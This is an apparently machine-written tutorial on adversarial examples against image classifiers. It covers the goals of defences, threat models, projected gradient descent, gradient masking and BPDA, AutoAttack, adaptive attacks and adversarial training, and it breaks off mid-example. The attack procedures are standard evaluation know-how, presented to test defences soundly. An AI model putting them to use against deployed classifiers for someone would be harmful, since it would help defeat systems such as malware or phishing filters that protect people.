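# Goals of defences against adversarial examples: robust classification, detection, input reconstruction and formal verification

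## Four things a defence can promise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have built such inputs against systems that recognise images, transcribe speech, filter spam and flag malicious software, and they have been proposing defences for more than a decade. Some defences are meant to keep the model's answer right, some to detect altered inputs, some to repair the input before it reaches the model, and some to prove that no alteration of a stated size can change the answer. Anyone choosing or judging a defence needs to know which goal it has, because good evidence that it meets that goal can be no evidence that it meets the others.

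### A classifier, an altered image and a way to measure the change

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. The correct label for x is y. If x is an image, it is a long row of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that give the brightness of each pixel (one number per pixel in greyscale, three in colour). Training adjusts the parameters of f, its internal numbers, so that f makes few mistakes on a collection of labelled examples.

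Researchers were already beating spam filters in 2004, before neural networks became the usual target, by changing the text of an e-mail (Serban, Poll and Visser, *Adversarial Examples*, 2018). The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could switch a network's prediction. Images altered to fool one network also tended to fool others with different layers or different training data.

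*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when shown it alone. GoogLeNet labelled the combined image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. No pixel value had changed by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

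*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) remarks that a wrong answer is trivial if the input does not resemble the original, so swapping the panda for a picture of a gibbon would not be an interesting attack. Every claim about a defence therefore needs a perturbation set, S(x), which contains all the altered versions x′ of the input x that the attacker is assumed able to produce. Researchers usually define it as a ball of radius epsilon (ε) around x, whose shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the l2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change.

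The l-infinity and l2 distances can give very different measures of the same change. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) follows the usual convention of an l-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. Changing each one by 8/255 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.031 but an l2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker limited to an l2 radius of 0.5 can change a single number by 0.5, which is far outside the l-infinity radius.

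In a toy example, a grey image of two pixels by two has the value 0.6 in both left pixels and 0.5 in both right pixels. A classifier adds up the left column, subtracts the sum of the right column and a further 0.1, and answers "edge" if the score is positive and "flat" otherwise. The score is 0.1, so the classifier correctly answers "edge". An attacker then darkens each left pixel by 0.03 and brightens each right pixel by 0.03, which lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the answer to "flat". The l-infinity distance between the original and altered images is 0.03, and the l2 distance is 0.06.

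Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule for a score of this kind. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. That is 0.12 for the toy example and about 92 for 3,072 inputs with the same weights, so changes too small to notice can add up. Not everyone accepts this as the whole explanation. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) report Tanay and Griffin's objection that the original score also grows with the number of inputs, so a long input is not fragile merely because it is long. A defender doesn't have to settle this dispute, since the altered inputs exist either way.

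### The promises and how each one breaks

Under robust classification, the defender promises that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

This promise also covers ordinary correctness, because S(x) includes the unaltered x. It fails for an input if even one x′ in S(x) gets the wrong label. The toy classifier meets it at ε = 0.02, where the worst alteration lowers the score by 0.08, but not at ε = 0.03.

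Detection adds one more possible output, "reject". The defender now promises that

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ in S(x).

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains that without the first half of that line, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfect. A detector can therefore fail either by accepting an altered input under a wrong label or by rejecting a clean one. Suppose the toy classifier rejects any score between −0.05 and 0.05. At ε = 0.03 the attacker can push the score no lower than −0.02, so every altered version of the image is either labelled "edge" or rejected, and the promise holds where robust classification had failed. But the detector also rejects some clean images that the plain classifier labels correctly, such as one with 0.57 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which scores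 0.04. Rejecting an attack counts as a success for the defender, though it may also suit an attacker who only wants the system to stop working.

For reconstruction, the defender supplies a map g that changes the input before classification, and promises that

f(g(x′)) = y for every x′ in S(x).

*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) states the aim as getting the label that the classifier would have given the clean input, and says that g(x′) need not equal x. This aim is slightly weaker than recovering the correct label y, because a repair that meets it also preserves any mistakes the classifier makes on clean inputs. In practice, g usually has to run on every input because the altered ones aren't identified in advance, so it must also leave clean inputs classifiable.

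In the toy example, let g round each pixel to the nearest tenth. The altered values 0.57 and 0.53 go back to 0.6 and 0.5, and the answer is "edge" again. But rounding can also create errors. Suppose an image has 0.56 on the left and 0.44 on the right, and an attacker who knows about the rounding moves each pixel by only 0.02, to 0.54 and 0.46. The plain classifier would still answer "edge", but rounding sends all four pixels to 0.5, so the answer becomes "flat". Something similar happened to a much more elaborate system that combined detectors with a network that repaired inputs. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, observed that an attacker who knows the defence can treat the repair network and classifier together as one new classifier. When the attack targeted the repair network, every adversarial example it produced got past the defence.

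Verification is a different kind of undertaking. The classifier f is already fixed, and the verifier tries to supply

a proof that f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

The proof for the toy classifier takes two lines. Each pixel can move the score by at most ε, so four pixels can move it by at most 4ε. The score starts at 0.1, so no alteration with ε below 0.025 can change the answer. That radius is a certificate, a proved distance within which the prediction at this input cannot change. The proof does not require trying any attacks, but it also does not improve the classifier, and an alteration of 0.03 works as well as before. The same reasoning is much harder for a deep network, and the most common failure is that the verifier stops without reaching a result. The other failure is proving robustness to the wrong set of alterations. For example, a certificate for small changes in brightness does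 not cover an attacker who shifts the picture sideways.

### Three accuracies

Each promise applies to one input at a time and holds for some inputs but not others, so researchers report shares of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly throughout S(x). Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that its answer stays the same throughout S(x).

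Testers can count clean and certified accuracy directly, but not robust accuracy, because S(x) holds far too many images to try. Instead, they run the strongest attack they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly, so the published figure is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) treats a failed attack as better evidence when the attack is stronger. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best attack makes it misclassify 350 of those, and a verifier proves 400 others stable. Clean accuracy is then 90%, measured robust accuracy 55% and certified accuracy 40%. The true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, because the remaining 150 images were neither misclassified under attack nor proved stable.

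Defended models usually have lower clean accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues found that it averaged 94.02% on CIFAR-10 for 12 undefended models and 87.72% for 66 defended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.78% and 71.66%. They tested whatever models were publicly available, and the designs differed between the two groups, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a particular model would lose if defended.

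### Why one goal was not enough

A defender who controls the training has the most direct route to robust classification. Adversarial training, which feeds the model altered inputs with their correct labels while it learns, gives the strongest robustness among methods that offer no proof of it, according to *Contract And Conquer* (2026). But many defenders use a model somebody else trained, or lack the resources to retrain it. Meng designed MagNet for them, so it leaves the classifier unchanged and reads only its final output. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) makes the same case for repairing inputs with a generative model, one trained to produce realistic images, which a defender can place in front of any classifier. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training copes poorly with kinds of attack it did not include,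 so each new kind requires retraining. These arguments come from people proposing repair methods, but the point about access to the model holds regardless. A repair method may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works, as MagNet did.

Detection is useful when people can act on the alarm. Metzen and colleagues had partly autonomous systems in mind, where a detector could switch off autonomous operation, call for a human and warn that someone might be manipulating the inputs. They froze the classifier and attached a small detecting network to it, so detection does not require retraining the classifier either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that works similarly. It sends pages to security analysts when its model is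 uncertain, whatever the cause. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, which put them outside any small ball around the original.

Rejecting an input may be as bad as misclassifying it when nobody is available to take over. Serban and colleagues give this as a reason to recover the correct label in safety-critical applications where the system cannot discard any input.

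Some defenders have to convince somebody else, such as a regulator, a customer or an internal safety board. Accuracy under attack is weak evidence for this. Serban and colleagues call it too simplistic for security contexts because it gives no certainty that a model is robust within any bounds. A model with 55% accuracy under current attacks may do worse against the next one, whereas a proof holds for its perturbation set against any future attack. The computation required keeps most defenders from asking for proofs, and Fenaux and colleagues say it often makes them impractical.

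### How surveys have sorted the defences

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) grouped defences by timing rather than by goal in *Adversarial Examples*, an early and much-used survey. They classed detection, input reconstruction and network verification as "reactive" defences, which detect adversarial examples after the network has been built. Their "proactive" defences, which make the network more robust before an attacker acts, were adversarial training, redesigned classifiers, and distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first.

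Verification seems out of place in that group, because a verifier can run before release, on test images that no attacker has touched, and does not react to anything. The survey's reasoning seems to be that verification starts from a finished network and checks whether an input satisfies or violates some property, which might expose attacks nobody has seen yet. In that sense, a verifier is a sort of detector. A year later, Serban and colleagues classed formal tools as "proactive" instead. This fits no better, because their own rule was that reactive defences leave the model unchanged, and a verifier does too. Both surveys sort defences by when or where they act, but verification shows that this does not settle what the defender is promising. Fenaux and colleagues come closer by separating provable defences from robust training, detection and purification, which is the current name for reconstruction.

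Vassilev and colleagues had a more practical question in March 2025, namely which defences had held up. They named three classes as resilient.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Serban and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | reactive | reactive | not among the resilient |
| Reconstruction | reactive | mostly reactive | not among the resilient |
| Formal verification | reactive | proactive | resilient |
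| Adversarial training | proactive | proactive | resilient |
| Distillation | proactive | proactive | not among the resilient |
| Randomized smoothing | not listed | not listed | resilient |

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label, which yields a certificate in the l2 norm. Adversarial training aims at robust classification without proof, smoothing builds a new classifier that comes with proofs, and formal verification supplies proofs about an existing network. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs and requires a lot of computation, that smoothing certifies only some of the test inputs, and that formal verification scales poorly and supports only certain operations inside the network.

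The list omits detection and reconstruction for different reasons. On detection, NIST cites ten published detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed, and Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. NIST does not assess reconstruction, and mentions a denoising model only as a component of randomized smoothing. The list records which methods have a track record against strong attacks and does not rank the goals, so a detector may still be useful to an operator with analysts on duty. But detectors and reconstruction methods lack that track record, so an operator who uses one needs evidence that it withstands attacks designed by someone who knew how it worked.

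## Writing down the attacker and the test

Evidence of that kind starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would prove the defence wrong. The claim "Our classifier resists adversarial examples" is false if the attacker may repaint the whole picture. If the defender can rule out each attack after seeing it, no experiment can refute the claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy within an l-infinity distance of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only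 send inputs and see outputs.

### A form for the attacker

A threat model can be written as five entries, which the table gives for a typical research benchmark and a hypothetical malware filter.

| Entry | Image classifier in a benchmark | Malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | any wrong label | a malicious file labelled harmless |
| Knowledge | everything except future random draws | design and training method, but not the parameters |
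| Queries | unlimited | 10,000 files, with only the label returned |
| Permitted changes | each number by up to 8/255 | any rewriting that keeps the file working |
| Cost of errors | all errors count the same | a missed malicious file costs $2,000, a false alarm $5 |

An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A defender should normally claim resistance to the attacker who accepts any wrong label, since a model that passes that test also resists one who wants a particular label. There are exceptions, such as ImageNet, where Athalye and colleagues used attacks that aim for a chosen label because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not matter, and malware detection, where only one direction of error helps the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues also separate attacks on a system's integrity, which include adversarial examples, from attacks on its availability.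 Someone who floods a detector with inputs it will reject is attacking availability, so a form that mentions only wrong labels omits that attacker.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are too vague. Athalye and colleagues found researchers using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different things, so they list the specifics instead: the model's architecture and parameters, the training algorithm and data, the random numbers drawn when the model runs, and whether the attacker can query it. They would grant every attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to work out from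 queries. Fresh random noise on each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector. Most researchers test against white-box attackers because they can mount the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

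A black-box attacker's chances depend on the number of queries allowed and the kind of output returned, since a list of probabilities reveals more than a single label. An operator can enforce a limit on queries, for example by blocking accounts, but cannot enforce one on the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A query limit also protects less than it seems to, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, and an attacker can build them on a home-made copy without querying the target.

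The perturbation set S(x) defines the changes an attacker may make, and a norm ball is only one choice. An attacker with a printed sticker can change a small patch of the image as much as they like. Others can rotate or shift the picture, or wear glasses, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the known ways to get people misidentified. A malware author can rewrite nearly the whole file as long as it still does its damage, so the new file need not be close to the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real threats poorly, but defend them as a first test because a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Passing the test does not show that the model would withstand such an attacker.

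A defender should set a detector's threshold according to the cost of its errors. Suppose a malware filter sees 99,900 harmless files and 100 malicious ones a day, and each false alarm costs $5 and each miss $2,000. At a lenient setting, the filter flags 1% of the harmless files and misses 10 malicious ones, which costs $24,995. At a strict setting, it flags 4% and misses 4, which costs $27,980, so the lenient setting is cheaper. If attackers adapt and the misses rise to 60 at the lenient setting and 30 at the strict one, the costs become $124,995 and $79,980. The strict setting is now cheaper, so a defender who measured errors only on ordinary traffic would choose the wrong threshold.

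### What a radius in one norm covers in another

Two defenders can both claim a radius of 0.5 and mean very different things. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the rule for converting a guarantee from one norm to another. If no alteration within an lp radius of r changes the prediction, and an input holds d numbers, the guarantee covers an lq attacker up to a radius of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

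An l2 guarantee of radius r covers an l-infinity attacker only up to radius r/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. An l-infinity attacker with radius ε can change all d values by ε at once, which is an l2 distance of ε√d, so the guarantee holds only if ε√d is at most r. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require an l2 radius of about 1.74.

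The gap widens as images grow. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers. Researchers often test these classifiers at an l2 radius of 3. Even a perfect guarantee at that radius would cover an l-infinity attacker only up to about 2/255.

Converting an l-infinity guarantee to l2 also gives a weak guarantee. An l-infinity guarantee of 8/255 covers an l2 attacker only up to 8/255, or 0.031, because that attacker may put the whole perturbation into a single input value. Adversarial examples may or may not exist beyond that limit, so the defender has to test or prove robustness in the norm that the attacker will use. Cullen and colleagues say a norm guarantee is unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and converting it to another norm does not fix this.

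Even within one norm, attacks with the same budget can alter an input in very different ways. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and attacks that use it tend to make large changes to a few numbers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether the attacks need such large changes by keeping the l1 budget fixed and capping how far any one number could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. So a defender who filters for a few glaring pixels is relying on how attack software tends to behave, which the threat model does not guarantee. Results for adversarially trained models varied more, and no single cap suited them all.

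### Projected gradient descent

Once the form is filled in, the tester has to search S(x) for an input that breaks the promise. Random search is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker who knows the parameters can do much better by following the gradient.

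The attack needs a loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to y. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the input, whether raising it would raise the loss and how steeply. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test, uses this as follows for an l-infinity ball of radius ε:

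1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: if a number has moved more than ε from its original value, return it to that limit, and keep every number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, often 100 times or more, and then start again from other random points.

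In symbols, each round sets

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))),

where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the input, and Π the projection. The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

The toy classifier from the previous section outputs "edge" while its score is positive, and its image has pixel values of 0.6 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Let ε be 0.03 and α be 0.02. To keep the numbers simple, the attack starts at the image itself. The loss rises when the left pixels darken and the right ones brighten, so the first step changes the values to 0.58 and 0.52 and lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.02. The second step gives 0.56 and 0.54. Each pixel is now 0.04 from its original value, so the projection moves the values back to 0.57 and 0.53. The score is now −0.02, so the classifier outputs "flat" and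 the attack has succeeded. A single step of 0.03 would also have succeeded, because this classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so taking small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one usually finds more adversarial examples.

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at each. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks in 2020. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation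 Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. For many other defences, though, PGD greatly overestimated robust accuracy.

### What counts as a successful attack

The search is the same for every goal, but the thing the tester is looking for differs.

| Goal | The attack succeeds if it finds an x′ in S(x) where | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classification | f(x′) is not y | clean accuracy |
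| Detection | f(x′) is neither y nor "reject" | share of clean inputs rejected at the same threshold |
| Reconstruction | f(g(x′)) is not y | clean accuracy with the repair step running |
| Verification | f(x′) is not y, although the verifier reported a proof | share of inputs proved, and share left unsettled |

To beat a detector, a single altered input has to fool the classifier and avoid being flagged. Attacking the classifier alone and then checking whether the detector flags the result is too weak a test, because a real attacker would target both. The loss therefore has to cover both, but simply adding a classifier loss to a detector loss can fail. PGD can raise the total by making the classifier ever more wrong while the detector still flags the input. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a higher value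 always means a stronger attack, and they found that many published tests had used losses without this property. With such a loss, even a perfect search for the highest value could miss an attack that exists.

An attack on a reconstruction defence has to go through the repair step g, because x′ is harmful only if it still works after repair. When the repair step is random, as many are, the tester must also say how often an attack has to work to count as successful. In some of their tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an input as broken only if the defended model got it wrong ten times out of ten.

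A single successful attack can refute a proof of robustness, but not a reported accuracy. If a defender reports 55% robust accuracy, a successful attack on one image doesn't refute the claim, because the figure already allows for 45% failures. If a verifier has proved that an image is stable, one counterexample inside the proved radius shows a mistake in the proof, the software or the assumptions, but one outside the radius does not. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to all defences. An attack that uses some other norm and exceeds an l2 distance of 1.5 doesn't refute a claim of robustness up to that distance, although it may show that the claim has little practical value.

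### When the gradient misleads

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following gradients, so it can fail when those gradients are uninformative. Under gradient masking, a defence looks strong for this reason, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples.

The rounding defence from the previous section shows how this happens. On the image with 0.56 on the left and 0.44 on the right, moving each pixel by 0.02 was enough to flip the answer. But rounding turns the original pixels into 0.6 and 0.4, and a tiny change to any of them doesn't change the result. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD started at the image never moves, and a tester who tried nothing else would wrongly report that the defence works.

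Athalye and colleagues get past such defences using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. If a repair step changes its input only slightly, the stand-in can return the input unchanged. In the toy example, this recovers the plain classifier's gradient, and one step of 0.02 flips the answer. If the defence is random, each run gives a different gradient, so the tester averages over many runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. If the defence feeds the input through a network repeatedly, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow extremely large. The tester can then use a stand-in or rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

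Since the defender may not know that a design masks gradients, Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make anyone suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited. An attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one of another class, so a working attack would always succeed.
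- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger ε brings no more successes.

The rounding defence clearly shows one of these signs. About one in twenty random points within 0.02 of the image changes the classifier's answer, but PGD started at the image finds none. Unsound gradients do not always produce these signs, so their absence is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound.

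Athalye and colleagues applied all this to the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held, although one had claimed only about 15% accuracy.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its designers' white-box tests, the encoding combined with adversarial training reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031. Adversarial examples borrowed from another model cut the accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. BPDA later cut it to 30%. Adversarial training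 without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues later saw this elsewhere and explained that a model doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training cannot find them.

### AutoAttack

Masking can also arise from the scale of a classifier's scores. A classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 10, 4 and 1, with the correct label first. The correct label's probability is 0.997, and the cross-entropy loss has a small but usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change which label the classifier picks for any input, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow.

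Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the example above, this ratio is 6/9 both before and after the multiplication. They also automated the step size, which testers had been choosing by hand, often badly. Their version of PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

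AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that a tester has nothing to tune:

- the automated PGD with cross-entropy;
- the automated PGD with the ratio loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of searching a fixed ball;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search limited to 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients and so cannot be misled by them.

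An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because different attacks break different images. One of the models Croce and Hein tested used a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that small changes to the input make the output jump. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB broke no images, leaving accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%. The two PGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack to 20.44%. Robust accuracy against all four attacks together was 18.50%.

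Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model kept 79.67% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but only 47.99% under Square Attack, and a black-box attack succeeding more often than a gradient-based one is a warning sign. Its designers had tested it properly and reported 43.17%, close to AutoAttack's 40.22%, but a tester who ran only PGD, the most popular attack, would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

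### Attacks made for one defence

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. The defence must also face an adaptive attack, which a tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues explain that a standard attack cannot replace an adaptive one because researchers developed and tuned every existing attack against earlier defences, so it may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. They give no weight to a defence that has withstood only attackers who didn't know about it.

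By 2020 most researchers accepted this. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and broke every one. For most, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model without the defence. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

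Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to cover different ideas, not at random, so the result does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. However, they did not pick the defences by outcome, and they reported every one they had chosen. The original evaluations went wrong mostly in their method. Designers often reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, usually close to plain gradient descent with a better loss, and needed no new techniques. An elaborate defence often depended on one or two parts, and the attack needed to target only those.

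Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack did expose the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All without being tailored to it. The two results are compatible because a fixed set of attacks can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. AutoAttack searches for inputs that a classifier mislabels, so a tester can run it unchanged on a model trained for robust classification. Much of the work of testing a detector or a reconstruction method is specific to the defence, because the tester has to add the detector's alarm to the loss or find a usable gradient through the reconstruction method's repair step.

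A reader can judge much of this from a defence's published test, without running any experiments. The threat model should be explicit, and the test should include an attack on the whole defended system and at least one attack that uses no gradients. A plot of accuracy against ε should show accuracy falling to zero as ε grows. The designers should say which attacks they built for this defence and why they expected them to work. If they list only standard attacks, the reported robust accuracy is an upper limit that they have not seriously tried to lower.

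### Tools and audits in 2026

Recent tools try to reduce the routine work in this testing. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source program that screens a model for gradient masking before attacking it under several norms and reporting the worst result. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under the l-infinity norm for which they had been ranked. The abstract describes this as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the experiments that gap is 11.2 points. The 23.5-point drop is consistent in direction with the conversion rule, since training against one norm guarantees little robustness under another. Its size depends on the radius the tester picks for each norm.

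The screening for masking deserves more caution. It detected 92% of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but Talluri had set the main threshold to reach that rate on those same 12. The main signal flags a model when the average gradient is large, even though the scaling problem described above makes the gradient vanish. The program partly compensates by also checking for a gap between white-box and black-box attacks and for sensitivity to noise. Among the ten leaderboard models, the main signal flagged Wong2020Fast, which uses a fast form of adversarial training. Croce and Hein's earlier results suggest this was a false alarm. The white-box attack PGD left that model with 45.90% accuracy and the black-box Square Attack left it with 53.32%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected when gradients aren't masked. Further testing is warranted whether or not such a screen flags a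 model.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* looks for a model's weakest points instead of measuring its average robustness. Before training, the auditor picks a few training images that are easy to push across a reference model's decision boundary, and gives each the label of the most plausible wrong class. These mislabelled images are the canaries. After robust training, the auditor checks, for each canary whose false label the model has learned, whether an alteration within the usual budget brings back the true label.

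When canaries made up 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, PGD restored the true label for 91.10% of the learned canaries in a model with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of normal images. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the auditor chose the canaries for their weakness and the attack pushed each one back towards the label that its appearance supports, which should be easier than pushing a normal image away from its correct label. Comparing the defences is more informative. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy, had almost the same robust accuracy as the first model (49.79% against 51.31%), but the attack restored the true label for only 64.29% of its learned canaries. Models with similar robust accuracy can therefore differ a good deal at their weakest points.

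No attack in the audit restored a canary's true label inside a certified radius, so the certified defences' proofs held. However, canaries had much smaller certified radii than normal images, with a mean l2 radius of 0.061 compared with 0.449 under randomized smoothing. An auditor needs control of the training data to run this test, so it suits a developer checking a model before release. A customer who receives a finished model can use only AutoAttack and any adaptive attack they can build, and they can build a good one only if the seller discloses how the defence works.

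## Training a model to keep the right answer

In adversarial training, the defender uses the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack to find an altered version of each training image with a high loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on that version. This method has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to about 74% since 2018, but it lowers clean accuracy, requires a lot of computation, and protects mainly against the kind of alteration used in training.

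### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss an attacker could cause there:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In a typical set-up, which Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used for a small network, the defender attacks each image with ten PGD steps of size ε/4, with ε at 8/255. The defender updates the parameters after every 128 images and goes through the training set 100 times.

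The toy classifier from the earlier sections can illustrate one training step. It computes D, the sum of the two left pixels minus the sum of the two right pixels, and gives the score wD + b, with w = 1 and b = −0.1. For training, the probability of "edge" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The training image is an edge, with both left pixels at 0.6 and both right pixels at 0.5.

1. As before, PGD with ε = 0.03 lowers the score from 0.1 to −0.02. D is now 0.08, the probability of "edge" is 0.495 and the loss is 0.703.
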